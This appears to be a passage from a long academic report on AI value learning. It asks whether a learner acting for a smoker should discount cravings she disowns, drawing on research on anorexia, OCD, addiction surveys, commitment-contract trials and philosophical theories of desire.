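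Religious writers noticed this pattern long before psychiatrists did. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, suffered from scruples and included notes on them in his *Spiritual Exercises*. A learner could look for the same signs, such as whether an act settles the worry that prompted it and whether the person applies the standard to anyone else. These signs don't show whether the person approves of the urge. They can also mislead, because a devout person may pray many times a day and hold himself to stricter rules than his neighbours without being ill.

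### What people with anorexia value

Endorsement is far more common in anorexia nervosa, in which people intensely fear gaining weight and restrict their eating until they are dangerously underweight. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews studies of why patients value the illness. In one, Norwegian researchers interviewed 18 women. In another, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one to it as a friend and one as an enemy. Patients in both studies said the illness gave them security, confidence and a sense of mastery, and helped them avoid painful feelings or communicate distress. In the letters to the enemy, patients complained of false promises, lost friends and wasted time.

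This attitude is closer to the willing addict's than to the unwilling one's, though many patients hold both. One participant in a study of people who used pro-anorexia websites said in one sentence that she both wanted and did not want to recover. In another Norwegian study, 27 of 36 women said that appreciating the benefits of the illness interfered with their wish to recover.

The most troubling result for the disownment test comes from a survey of 233 women with anorexia, also described by Gregertsen and colleagues. Women who believed more strongly in the benefits of their illness had more severe symptoms, but severity was not linked to how strongly they felt its drawbacks. A learner that relied on how much a woman valued her illness would therefore tend to discount the drive to lose weight least in the women with the worst symptoms. The survey can't show whether valuing the illness makes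 it worse or the reverse, but the learner would have the same problem either way.

Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents for *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*. They also gave the patients a standard test of competence to decide about treatment. The researchers found difficulties in thinking and changes in values, and concluded that anorexia may impair competence in ways that traditional legal approaches do not capture.

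*Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women from four treatment centres in southern England, aged 15 to 26, who had anorexia or had recently had it. Doctors had formally detained only two of them, but 15 said they had at some point lost their free choice about treatment, for example because a doctor threatened to detain them. Many thought people with anorexia become less able to decide about treatment, partly because the illness comes to feel like part of their identity and changes what they value.

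All 29 women thought it right to treat a patient against her will to save her life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were grateful for it afterwards. When life was not in danger, most thought formal compulsion would not bring real recovery, which they believed needed some cooperation from the patient. Nearly all the women were in contact with treatment services, so the study is less informative about patients who left treatment for good.

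The craving a person disowns can also be a healthy one, as in anorexia. *Being and doing anorexia nervosa*, a first-person account, describes someone who "desperately wanted to eat" but could not allow herself to, for fear of gaining weight. She was trying to suppress her appetite, so a learner that discounted disowned cravings would give her hunger little weight and leave food off her shopping list. In hospital, where she had to finish her meals, she in some respects enjoyed eating and was grateful that it was compulsory.

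### Desires people learn to reject

The best-known example of a good desire that a person disowns comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is theft, and he feels wicked for doing it. In a passage that Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) quote in *Huck vs. Jojo*, he thinks that Providence is slapping him in the face. Even so, when men come looking for runaways, he keeps them away with a lie about smallpox on the raft.

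Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, use the term inverse akrasia for cases like Huck's, in which the act is right and the judgement is wrong. If a person's real self consisted of his reflective judgements or his second-order volitions, Huck's sympathy for Jim would not be part of his real self, and he would deserve no credit for acting on that sympathy, but most readers think he does.

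Arpaly and Schroeder replace the real self with the whole self, so that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act are integrated into the person's overall personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep-seated and does not conflict with other deep-seated beliefs and desires. Huck's loyalty to Jim could qualify even though he condemns it. In the novel, Huck writes a letter to Jim's owner and then tears it up. A learner that discounted what he disowned would have helped him send it.

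*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke 2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons Arpaly draws from it. That objection matters less for value learning than for interpreting Twain, because Arpaly's argument needs only a possible person like Huck. A larger limitation is that Arpaly and Schroeder are writing about praise. Their argument shows that a disowned desire can express who someone is, but not that satisfying it is good for him. Helping Jim may be bad for Huck, who expects to go to hell for it.

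That extra step is easier when the desire is for love. Suppose a man's church taught him that his attraction to other men is a sickness. He prays every morning to be rid of it, avoids acting on it most of the time, and has paid for a programme that promises to change his sexual orientation. The same evidence made Mara's disowning of her craving look worth respecting, so if a learner should halve the weight of her craving, it should also halve the weight of his wish for a partner. Most people would think this a serious mistake, because a loving relationship may be among the best things his life could contain.

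American psychiatrists once applied something like the disownment test to homosexuality. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classing homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, but the 1980 edition of its manual kept a diagnosis called "ego-dystonic homosexuality" for people who were distressed by their attraction and wanted to change it. The Association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, noting that almost all gay people in the United States first go through a phase like this. So the distress was better evidence of how American society treated gay people than of anything wrong with their desires.

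The whole-self theory does not clearly settle the man's case, because his attraction and his faith are both deep-seated and conflict with each other. The learner also cannot safely ask other people which one reflects his true self. A post on Oxford University Press's blog describes research by Newman, Knobe and Bloom on a man with this kind of conflict between feelings and beliefs. People's own moral views appeared to determine which side they took to be his true self. A designer who trained a learner to find people's true selves might therefore be training it to agree with the designer's moral views.

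Philosophers disagree about whether to keep the idea of a real self. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, some of its defenders now say that a person's real self consists of what she cares about, whether or not she endorses it. The paper itself argues against talk of real selves. A learner that gave up looking for a real self could instead estimate whether getting what a person craves would be good for her.

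### Attraction instead of approval

The philosopher Chris Heathwood works within the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes better the more of her desires come true. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he argues that "desire" has two senses and that only one matters to welfare. His answer doesn't depend on whether the person disowns the desire.

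In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, so a person who acts voluntarily always does what she most wants. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it and to look forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing to go for a walk after a morning's work but visiting a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling chooses the visit, so he wants it more in the behavioural sense, but he could still truthfully say that he has no desire to go.

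The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that makes him wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes extremely painful if he does not take the drug within an hour. He always has plenty of it. A theory that counted every satisfied desire as a benefit would imply that Parfit had made him better off. Heathwood thinks this addict probably feels no enthusiasm for the drug, in which case satisfying his desire does him no good. Heathwood groups him with a man in Warren Quinn's example who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees for no reason.

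If the drug does appeal to the addict, Heathwood reaches the opposite conclusion. As long as the drug has no bad effects, the addict benefits from satisfying his desire, "even if the addict wishes not to have the addiction". Heathwood compares giving him the drug to introducing someone to a new food or hobby.

| Case | Disowns the desire? | Finds its object appealing? | Disownment test | Heathwood's criterion |
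|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-washer with insight | Yes | No | Discount it | Does not count |
| Addict who feels no enthusiasm for the drug but does not mind his addiction | No | No | Count it in full | Does not count |
| Addict who finds a harmless drug appealing but wishes he were not addicted | Yes | Yes | Discount it | Counts |
| Man ashamed of his attraction to men | Yes | Yes | Discount it | Counts |
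| Frankfurt's willing addict | No | Yes | Count it in full | Counts |

The two tests give different results in the three middle cases. The disownment test gives full weight to a mere habit in the second case because nobody has objected to it, and it penalises a man for his upbringing in the fourth. Heathwood's answers to both seem better. His answer to the third is more controversial, and it should worry a designer, because a learner that accepted it would have a reason to give people appealing cravings that it could easily satisfy.

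Heathwood's criterion also changes how the learner should think about Mara's attempt to quit. He describes a smoker who resists almost constant cravings for a month because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. Every day the smoker does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he would call the month terrible. Heathwood explains that cigarettes appealed to the smoker and not smoking did not, so the month was full of frustrated desires. Heathwood thinks that quitting is good for the smoker, but that the benefit comes later.

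Suppose that when Mara quits, her unmet craving makes each of the first 30 evenings worse by 3, and every later evening is better by 0.5. She loses 90 over the month and needs another 180 evenings to make up the loss. A learner that halved her craving because she disowned it would estimate the loss at 45 and expect her to make it up in 90 evenings. It would still encourage her to quit, but it would underestimate how hard the month would be and how much help she would need.

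Heathwood says that genuine attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, because people's choices don't always reflect it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the strength of behavioural desire, which depends on what someone would choose. The learner therefore cannot estimate genuine attraction by multiplying the strength of behavioural desire by some factor. It would need other evidence, such as how eagerly Mara talks about a cigarette before she has one.

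The criterion has difficulty with some psychiatric cases. Many people with anorexia are genuinely attracted to being thin, so on Heathwood's view getting thinner is good for them in one respect. The illness can still be terrible for them overall, because it frustrates other desires and may kill them before they can satisfy many more. The hand-washer finds washing unappealing, but she isn't indifferent like Quinn's radio man, because the thought of leaving her hands unwashed repels her. Heathwood counts genuine aversions as well as attractions, so although her urge may deserve no weight as a desire to wash, something bad still happens to her when she resists it.

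### Purposes

Cravings are sometimes tied to needs that the person doesn't want to disown. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that people with addictions often use drugs for a purpose. Drugs can relieve pain, grief, anxiety and loneliness, and people who have few other sources of relief have a reason to keep taking them, even when the consequences are severe. The patients who wrote letters to their anorexia similarly described it as a source of safety and a refuge from painful feelings.

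A single weight on cravings cannot represent mixed motives. Suppose Mara's pull toward smoking has a strength of 3, of which 2 comes from lonely evenings when the tobacconist is someone to talk to and 1 from a craving for nicotine. Her reasons against smoking have a strength of 2. If the learner halves the whole pull, it gets 1.5 and leaves cigarettes off the list, and Mara stays at home by herself. If it halves only the craving, it gets 2.5 and buys them, even though she has paid to quit. A learner that identified why she smokes could suggest that she meet a friend on those evenings. That would remove the part of the pull that comes from loneliness, and the remaining craving of 1 would be too weak to outweigh her reasons against smoking, even at full weight.

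Pickard's argument has limits. Someone may start drinking out of loneliness and then lose friends because of it, so that drinking now causes most of the distress it relieves. People may also invent a purpose afterwards to explain a habit. The argument is still a useful warning against assuming that disownment settles the question, because a person who says "I wish I didn't drink" has not said that she would be content with her life without alcohol.

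### The distress of going without

Withdrawal and anxiety are bad for a person however the learner weighs the desire behind them. The learner should therefore record the value of the thing craved separately from the badness of going without it, and apply the craving weight only to that value. Parfit's addict, for example, gains nothing from wanting the drug and getting it, but a dose each morning spares him severe pain. It would be cruel to withhold his supply on the ground that his craving counts for nothing.

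Withholding a drug can also be dangerous. A person who drinks heavily every day and stops abruptly can have seizures and may die. A learner that removed alcohol from such a person's shopping list because he disowned his craving could kill him. He would need medical supervision, which the learner could help him arrange.

The hand-washer has a better reason to resist, because her distress can fade. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment, the patient agrees to face what frightens her without performing the ritual. Suppose her anxiety is 4 on the first evening without washing and falls by 0.5 each evening she resists, while the harm from washing, in lost time and damaged skin, is 1.5 an evening.

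| | Total cost after 4 evenings | After 8 | After 12 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She washes | 6 | 12 | 18 | 45 |
| She resists, and the anxiety fades | 13 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| She cannot wash, and the anxiety does not fade | 16 | 32 | 48 | 120 |

The urge has a weight of 0 in every row. Treatment is worth the distress if it lasts more than 12 evenings, but a learner that just stopped ordering soap might put her in the bottom row, which is worst for her at every point. The learner can't tell from her attitude to the urge which of the two lower rows she will be in. That depends on whether she has agreed to the treatment, whether someone is helping her and how she is getting on.

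Relief from distress can also mislead a learner that gives it too much weight. According to *Externalizing your eating disorder* (Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues, 2021), eating less relieves anxiety and low mood to some extent in people with anorexia, while eating and gaining weight make both worse. Patients have to endure that distress before other thoughts and feelings can return. A learner that minimised their distress each evening would therefore help them to starve.

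### Repairing the test

Defenders of disownment might reply that a person's verdict on her own desire should count only if she is well informed and nobody has pressured her into it. The value learner would then give full weight to the desires of the man whose church taught him that he was sick, because his shame rests on a false belief and a threat. It would also remove the weight that the hand-washer's desire gained when she became convinced that washing keeps her child alive.

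This is an improvement, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose the man's church tells him nothing false about illness and doesn't threaten him. It teaches only that some desires are unworthy of him, and he agrees. Learning more facts would not correct him. The defender must either accept his judgment or say that the church was wrong about what makes a life good.

Treatment for anorexia raises the same problem, because clinicians teach patients to disown the illness. Voswinkel and colleagues interviewed 14 young women at a Dutch eating disorders centre about this approach, called externalising. Some of the women saw anorexia as their identity, some as alien, and others as another side of themselves. Their views could change. One recalled thinking at first that she was her eating disorder and later, as she got better, that she had one.

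A church that teaches a gay man to see his desire as alien is doing something similar in form to a clinic that teaches a patient to see her fear of food as alien, sometimes with similar pressure from parents. Most of us want the learner to accept the result in the clinic and reject it in the church, probably because we think love is good for people and starvation is not. If so, we are judging the desires themselves and using the condition about information and pressure mostly to confirm that judgement.

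The defender could also apply the condition to endorsement, so that a patient's approval of her anorexia counts only if she is competent. But many patients are competent by the usual standards. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 adult women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full mental capacity. Some commentators would add a test for pathological values, such as an extreme preference for thinness. But *The ability to value* argues that clinicians would then be deciding which values are correct, and *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* warns of circular reasoning, in which having anorexia is treated as proof of incapacity.

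A court has to decide such cases one at a time. In a 2023 English judgment, the court found that an intelligent woman could not make decisions about her nutrition, although she understood that she would certainly die if she went on eating 260 calories a day. *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes how the judge had to explain that the illness had taken this ability away. A value learner working from a shopping list would have to judge such a case without a hearing, independent evidence or an appeal.

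Another repair is to count a person's verdict only if she would still agree with it later. Many of the women in Oxford later agreed with treatment they had resisted, so their earlier refusals would not count. In *'Terminal anorexia'*, a man writes that in early 2022 he would probably have welcomed a diagnosis that gave him permission to die, and that he had capacity at the time. He now hopes that his life can have a purpose, so this rule would have protected him. But people can also come to endorse what others have done to them. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a man is glad of his conspiracy theories once he believes them. A gay man may sincerely thank the programme that taught him to live alone. The learner would still need to decide which changes of mind count as recovery.

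A more modest defender could treat disownment as evidence instead of as the test. People who wish a craving away often get little pleasure from satisfying it, and they often know about drawbacks that don't show in their behaviour. Mara's morning remark would then prompt the learner to look at what she likes, what she uses cigarettes for and how she feels without them. But this gives up the discounting view's main attraction, which was that Mara, not the designer, decided what to correct.

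It also means the learner will sometimes reject what people say about themselves. About half of the women Voswinkel and colleagues interviewed had felt that staff or relatives wrongly attributed some of their behaviour to anorexia. One said her parents had learned at the clinic to dismiss things she said as "the eating disorder speaking", which infuriated her. Voswinkel and colleagues call this a possible case of epistemic injustice, in which prejudice leads others to treat someone as an unreliable source of knowledge. Yet many of the women found the approach helpful, and some thought it necessary.

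According to TherapyToronto's *Anorexia nervosa study finds presence of inner conflicts over the 'real' self*, the Oxford researchers believe that the distinction between an authentic and an inauthentic self cannot justify overriding a patient's refusal of treatment, but that their findings are a reason not simply to accept the refusal. A learner could take a similar middle position. It could ask again on another day, offer to put the person in touch with someone who can help, and ask her what she thinks the drive does for her before it decides how much the drive should count.

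## What addicted people say about their cravings, and what they do

Mara disowns her craving every morning, but she is hypothetical. Her case is a guide to real people only if many of them feel as she does, still feel that way when they decide whether to use, and will give something up to act on that feeling. Large surveys cover regret, quitting and treatment. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which people's choices meant giving up money or medication.

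### Smokers who wish they had never started

Fong and colleagues (2004), in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, surveyed more than 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. About nine in ten in each country agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had it to do over again. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, found a lower share in a nationally representative 2014 survey of US adults, where 71.5 per cent of smokers regretted starting. The two surveys reached people in different ways, so the gap doesn't show that regret has become rarer.

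Regret about starting is weak evidence about how much a craving should count now. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner may regret the years that built up her habit and still be right to smoke tonight. A wish to stop is more relevant. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7 per cent wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent tried during the year, but only 8.8 per cent succeeded.

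Attempts to quit support the discounting view better than wishes to quit do, because an attempt takes effort and causes discomfort. Defenders of rational addiction can reply, as Becker and Murphy did, that smokers fail while they look for a bearable way to stop. That reply is less convincing because *Adult Smoking Cessation* reports that only 38.3 per cent of those who tried to quit used counselling or medication, and someone looking for the least painful method would surely try the aids that doctors recommend. The reply might still hold if smokers don't know about these aids or cannot get them, since only about half of the smokers who saw a health professional that year were advised to quit.

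Nayak and colleagues found more regret among older smokers, but in 2024, according to the American Cancer Society, smokers aged 18 to 24 tried to quit more often than older adults and succeeded more often. (The society counts stopping for more than a day as an attempt and stopping for at least six months as a success.) This may be because people who find quitting easy stop smoking early, so the smokers who remain at 60 include many who have tried and failed. If so, regret is most common where the habit is hardest to break. That would help a learner that relies on disownment, but Gregertsen and colleagues reported the reverse about anorexia, where the women with the worst symptoms valued their illness most.

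Plans to quit also vary widely between countries. *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*, which used a 2020 survey, found that 66.4 per cent of Korean smokers intended to quit, but only 35.4 per cent intended to within six months. It lists the six-month figure for other countries, including 48 per cent in Brazil, 43 per cent in Canada, 33 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in Germany. Nicotine is the same drug everywhere, so some of this variation probably comes from prices, health campaigns and social attitudes to smoking. Critics of the disownment test can fairly say that a learner relying on it would treat a German and a Canadian with equal cravings differently because of where they live.

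A defender of the test can correctly answer that planning to quit within six months is not the same as wishing to be free of the craving. But this distinction also weakens the defender's own evidence, because regretting the first cigarette, wanting to quit and planning to quit are all attitudes to smoking rather than to the craving. A smoker might want to quit for the sake of his lungs and still be fond of the craving.

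### People who see no need for treatment

The 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which drew on more than 60,000 people, estimates that 44.6 million people in the US aged 12 or older had a substance use disorder in the past year (Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration [SAMHSA], 2026). This category covers alcohol and drugs but not tobacco. Most people who needed treatment did not get any.

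SAMHSA asks people who had no treatment whether they looked for it and, if not, whether they thought they should get it. In the 2024 survey, 95.6 per cent of untreated adults with a disorder answered no to both questions, 3.8 per cent thought they should get treatment but had not looked for it, and 0.7 per cent had looked for it.

Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders* reports that 94.5 per cent of adults with a disorder, or 34.9 million, saw no need for treatment in 2025. But SAMHSA counts 42.7 million adults with a disorder, and 34.9 million is only 82 per cent of them, so the 94.5 per cent must be a share of untreated adults. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns that changes to the treatment questions make the 2025 estimates of perceived need incomparable with earlier ones, so the small fall from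 2024 is not evidence of a trend.

At face value, then, only about one untreated adult in twenty resembles Mara. That figure may be too low, because someone can badly want to drink less and still think that treatment is for other people. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) reports that 82.5 per cent of untreated adults with a disorder who did see a need for treatment gave as one of their reasons for not getting it that they should be able to handle their alcohol or drug use on their own. Smokers show a similar gap between wanting to quit and using treatment. Of every 100 American smokers in 2022, about 68 wanted to quit, but only about 20 tried with the help of counselling or medication.

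A question about treatment therefore understates how many people want to stop. This probably does not explain the whole difference, though, because the 2025 survey also asked adults whether they had ever had a problem with drugs or alcohol, and only 30.6 million said yes. Even if all of them had a disorder in the past year, that would leave 12.1 million adults, or 28 per cent of those with a disorder, who did not think they had ever had a problem. The true share must be higher, because many of the 30.6 million recovered long ago.

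This gives some support to the view that a learner should count cravings in full. If most people with a disorder have no complaint about what they want, the learner has no conflict to resolve in their case. The severity figures also support this view. Addiction Policy Forum reports that 54.1 per cent of people with a disorder in 2025 had a mild one, meaning they met two or three of the eleven diagnostic criteria. Some of them may drink or smoke cannabis a little too much and enjoy it.

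Critics of the disownment test take the same figures as evidence that it fails. In 2024, according to SAMHSA, 27.9 per cent of people with a severe disorder received treatment, compared with 6.4 per cent of those with a mild one. Nearly all untreated adults saw no need for treatment, so a learner that waited for them to disown their cravings would wait a long time. These people may also be less content than their answers on treatment suggest, because one of the criteria for a disorder is a persistent desire to cut down, or failed attempts to do so. Some of those who saw no need for treatment had probably reported in the same survey that they could not cut down.

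Mixed attitudes are common even among the small group who thought they needed treatment. In 2025, 68.4 per cent of them said one reason they went without it was that they were not ready to stop or cut back. These people accept that something is wrong but, unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, do not yet want to stop, so vetoing their cravings would go well beyond what they have asked for.

### The same dose, before and after

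A survey records a person's view of a drug at one moment, and that view may depend on how recently she took it. Badger and colleagues (2007), as summarised in Jarrett's *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (2007), tested this over eight weeks with 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a medication that replaces it. The researchers offered them real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, to be taken five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they offered the choice just before a participant's current dose, when he or she was craving, and sometimes just after it.

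Participants who had just had their medication valued a future extra dose at a median of $35, while those still waiting for their medication valued it at $60. When the researchers offered an extra dose immediately, craving participants valued it at $75.

Present bias might explain why people in the same state valued a dose now at $15 more than a dose in five days. It can't explain the gap between $35 and $60, because the delay was five days in both cases. The difference was in how the participants felt when they chose. According to Jarrett, the researchers concluded that addicts "under-appreciate the effects of deprivation" when they are not deprived.

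The participants would be overdue for a dose again on the day in question, so they probably forecast better while craving than while calm. This is a problem for anyone who trusts people's calm judgments. Suppose that in the morning Mara underestimates her evening craving by the same proportion, expecting a strength of 1.75 (35/60 of 3) when it will be 3. If her reasons not to smoke have a strength of 2, she plans to abstain and then smokes. The table compares this case with the present-biased Mara, for whom the later harm is 4 but feels like 2 in the evening.

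| Why Mara's plan reverses | Balance when she plans | Balance on the night | Balance after correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| She underestimates the craving | −0.25 | +1 | +1 |

The woman behaves the same way in both rows, but her mistake is the evening's choice in the first and the morning's plan in the second. A learner that always sided with orders placed a day ahead would be right in only one of these cases. Badger and colleagues' method could tell them apart, because a purely present-biased smoker would value a cigarette next Tuesday equally whether or not she was craving one when asked.

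Defenders of discounting can reply that an amount of money measures how strongly someone wants a dose, and everybody agrees that craving raises that. Under Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing, the $35 could be nearer to what the dose is worth, and the extra $25 could reflect stronger craving rather than greater value. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it measured what people would give up for the dose and not what the dose did for them. Some of the $25 must be justified, though, since a person who is overdue for medication feels worse and the dose relieves that. The evidence is also thin, with only 13 participants, all of them in treatment and choosing a medication rather than heroin.

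### Judgement shift

Craving may change a person's opinions as well as her valuations. The philosopher Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often changes what a person judges to be best, so that when she gives in she sincerely thinks it is a good idea. Holton calls this judgement shift. The old judgement comes back afterwards, along with the regret. On the usual picture of weak will, by contrast, Mara lights a cigarette while thinking that she should not.

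In *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy proposes an explanation for why addicts change their minds about using. Away from the drug, the addict judges that she should abstain. A cue then makes her brain's dopamine system signal that something valuable is available, which conflicts with that judgement. Revising the judgement removes the conflict, so she comes to think that using is fine this once. The revised judgement lasts only as long as the cues do, so she goes back and forth between the two judgements.

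The neuroscientist Marc Lewis (2011) describes brain evidence that fits this account. He argues that dopamine-driven craving peaks when drugs, alcohol or gambling become available, and that addiction makes people impulsive in the moment and distorts how they appraise their options over the long run. He also rejects having to call addiction either a disease or a decision, because addicts do make bad choices and neuroscience can explain how.

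If judgement shift is common, people disown their cravings only some of the time. Each morning Mara sincerely says she wishes she did not want cigarettes, but in the evening she might say, just as sincerely, that she does not mind wanting one. A learner that set w from her latest attitude would use 0.5 in the morning and 1 in the evening, so the discount would disappear whenever she was about to smoke. The surveys probably miss this, because most people answer questions about quitting when they are not reaching for a cigarette. The reported shares of smokers who regret smoking or want to stop may be accurate for calm moments but far too high for the moments when people smoke.

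Holton's own account of willpower gives the discounting side a way to respond. He thinks people form resolutions, which are intentions meant to hold out against inclinations they expect to have later. When the evening comes, a person who has made a resolution can reasonably refuse to reconsider it, because she made it for this situation. Her resolution is a better reason to follow morning Mara than the fact that her wish is second-order. But on this account the learner may hold her only to what she has resolved, not to everything she wishes. If Mara resolves not to smoke on weekdays, the learner can hold her to that until Friday but not at the weekend.

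Those who would count the craving in full can object that a resolution is only as good as the forecast behind it. Badger and colleagues' participants had years of experience with opioids and still misjudged, a few minutes after a dose, how much they would want the next one. A smoker may resolve to quit each morning because she cannot remember properly how the evening felt. Her morning judgement always returns, but that is no reason to favour it, because her evening judgement returns just as reliably. Levy's account gives a reason to prefer the morning judgement, since a cue produces the evening one without telling her anything new about cigarettes. But this reason treats the evening judgement as a mistake, so it supports correcting Mara's evening judgement more directly than it supports discounting the cravings she disowns.

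### Smokers who put their own money at risk

People's willingness to risk money to restrict themselves is harder to dismiss than their statements. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a commitment contract called CARES with smokers in the Philippines. A smoker who signed up put money into a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Smokers who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. A person whose plans stayed consistent over time would not want such a contract.

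The researchers offered the contract to randomly chosen smokers. Of these, 11 per cent signed up, and everyone offered it, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. The difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake any longer.

If the offer changed nothing for people who turned it down, all of that gain came from the 11 per cent who accepted, so the contract raised their chance of passing by 3/11, or about 27 percentage points. That is a large effect for a savings account. Even so, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that 66 per cent of the smokers who signed up failed to quit. On that assumption, of every 100 people who signed, roughly 27 quit because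 of the contract, 7 would have quit anyway, and 66 kept smoking and lost their deposit.

These results contradict the strict version of rational addiction for at least some smokers. They fit present-biased smokers who anticipate the problem but underestimate it. Bernheim and Rangel's warning about taxes also applies to the 66, since a penalty that does not prevent the purchase only makes the smoker poorer.

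The trial fits Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation less well. A deposit raises the cost of smoking but leaves the cigarettes within reach. In their model, a higher price makes a tempted smoker's struggle harder, so few such smokers would volunteer. They might do so if several months without cigarettes would weaken the temptation, and the result at twelve months suggests that this can happen. That result also meets George's condition for restricting later choices, which is that the restriction should change a person's preferences in a way she prefers.

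Those who would count the craving in full can point to the 89 per cent of smokers who turned down the device. If most smokers want to quit, it is strange that so many refused something that works. Some may have expected to quit without help, lacked spare money or distrusted the bank. Even so, the learner cannot assume that everyone who says he wants to quit would accept a penalty for failing.

In the same trial, the researchers offered other smokers free cards with pictures meant to help them resist cravings, and over 99 per cent accepted. A year later, J-PAL reports, fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they were, about 5 per cent still used them, and the cards had no effect on quitting. Unlike risking money, which was good evidence of a wish to stop, accepting the cards was almost no evidence of one. It is less clear how much of the contract's effect came from the money,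 because deposit collectors also visited some clients frequently. Giné and colleagues disclosed ties to stickK.com, a company that sells commitment contracts online. Karlan was its president and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

### Giving up pay to stay sober

The economist Frank Schilbach found more demand for commitment among drinkers. His *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) describes a three-week field experiment with 229 low-income workers in India. He gave some of them daily payments that depended on a breathalyser test, and all of them a place to save money. The payments reduced daytime drinking, and greater sobriety raised savings by 50 per cent. Changes in income and spending on alcohol did not seem to fully explain that rise.

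Schilbach also let some workers choose between payments for sobriety and unconditional payments. When the unconditional payment was at least as large, someone who expected to be sober anyway would gain nothing by choosing the conditional one, and someone who expected to drink would lose money. Yet over half of the participants were willing to give up money to get the incentive to stay sober. They were paying to make their own drinking more expensive, which neither Becker and Murphy's planner nor a contented drinker should do.

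This is much higher than the 11 per cent in the Philippines, but the comparison isn't a fair measure of how widespread the wish for restraint is, because the Indian workers gave up part of a payment the researcher was offering, whereas the Filipino smokers put in their own savings. People who saw the researchers every day may also have wanted to please them. Still, the choices cost real money to people who had very little.

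The savings result also supports the mistake-correcting side. Alcohol appears to have made the men worse at saving, a decision that has nothing to do with craving a drink. The learner therefore has a reason to be wary of orders that a person places while drunk, whether or not he disowns his drinking. The experiment gives less evidence about disownment. The workers wanted to be sober during the day, but a man can want that and still look forward to drinking at night. A single craving weight of 0.5 on alcohol would misrepresent him, because he objects strongly to drinking at noon but not to drinking in the evening.

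### Taxes and happiness

Cigarette taxes reach far more smokers than commitment contracts do. Gruber and Mullainathan (2005), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, matched cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada to surveys in which people rated their own happiness. Because a tax makes some smokers quit and so changes who is in the group, they used other characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to smoke. In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to everyone else when taxes went up.

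Rational addiction theory predicts the opposite, while present-bias models allow for a gain. The result is therefore among the best evidence for the mistake-correcting position, because it measures how people fare instead of inferring it from what they buy.

Gruber and Mullainathan's finding that cigarette taxes seem to benefit likely smokers is open to several replies. Gul and Pesendorfer compare such taxes to forced surgery, which patients are glad of once the pain is over. Another reply is that likely smokers differ from other people in income and education. If a government raised cigarette taxes while also doing something else that helped poorer people, the tax would seem to benefit likely smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan report that their finding survived a wide range of checks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A defender of the theory could also deny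 that answers to a question about happiness measure welfare. But that would leave choices as the only evidence of what is good for a smoker, and the two theories interpret choices differently.

The finding averages over everyone likely to smoke, so it doesn't show whether people who disowned their cravings gained more than people who liked them. If the gains went mainly to smokers who wanted to quit, that would favour a learner that relies on whether people disown their cravings. If the gains were just as large for contented smokers who smoke more than they plan to, that would favour a learner that relies on detecting mistakes.

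## Inferring disownment from behaviour and testimony

Surveys and trials describe groups of smokers, but a learner that shops for Mara has to know whether she disowns her craving. Even if it could watch everything she does indefinitely, it could not tell from her behaviour alone whether she likes smoking or smokes under compulsion, because she would act the same way in either case.

### Any behaviour fits any reward function

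Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner, which contains all her rationality and biases, turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what she does in each situation. A learner sees the policy and must infer a planner and a reward function that would produce it.

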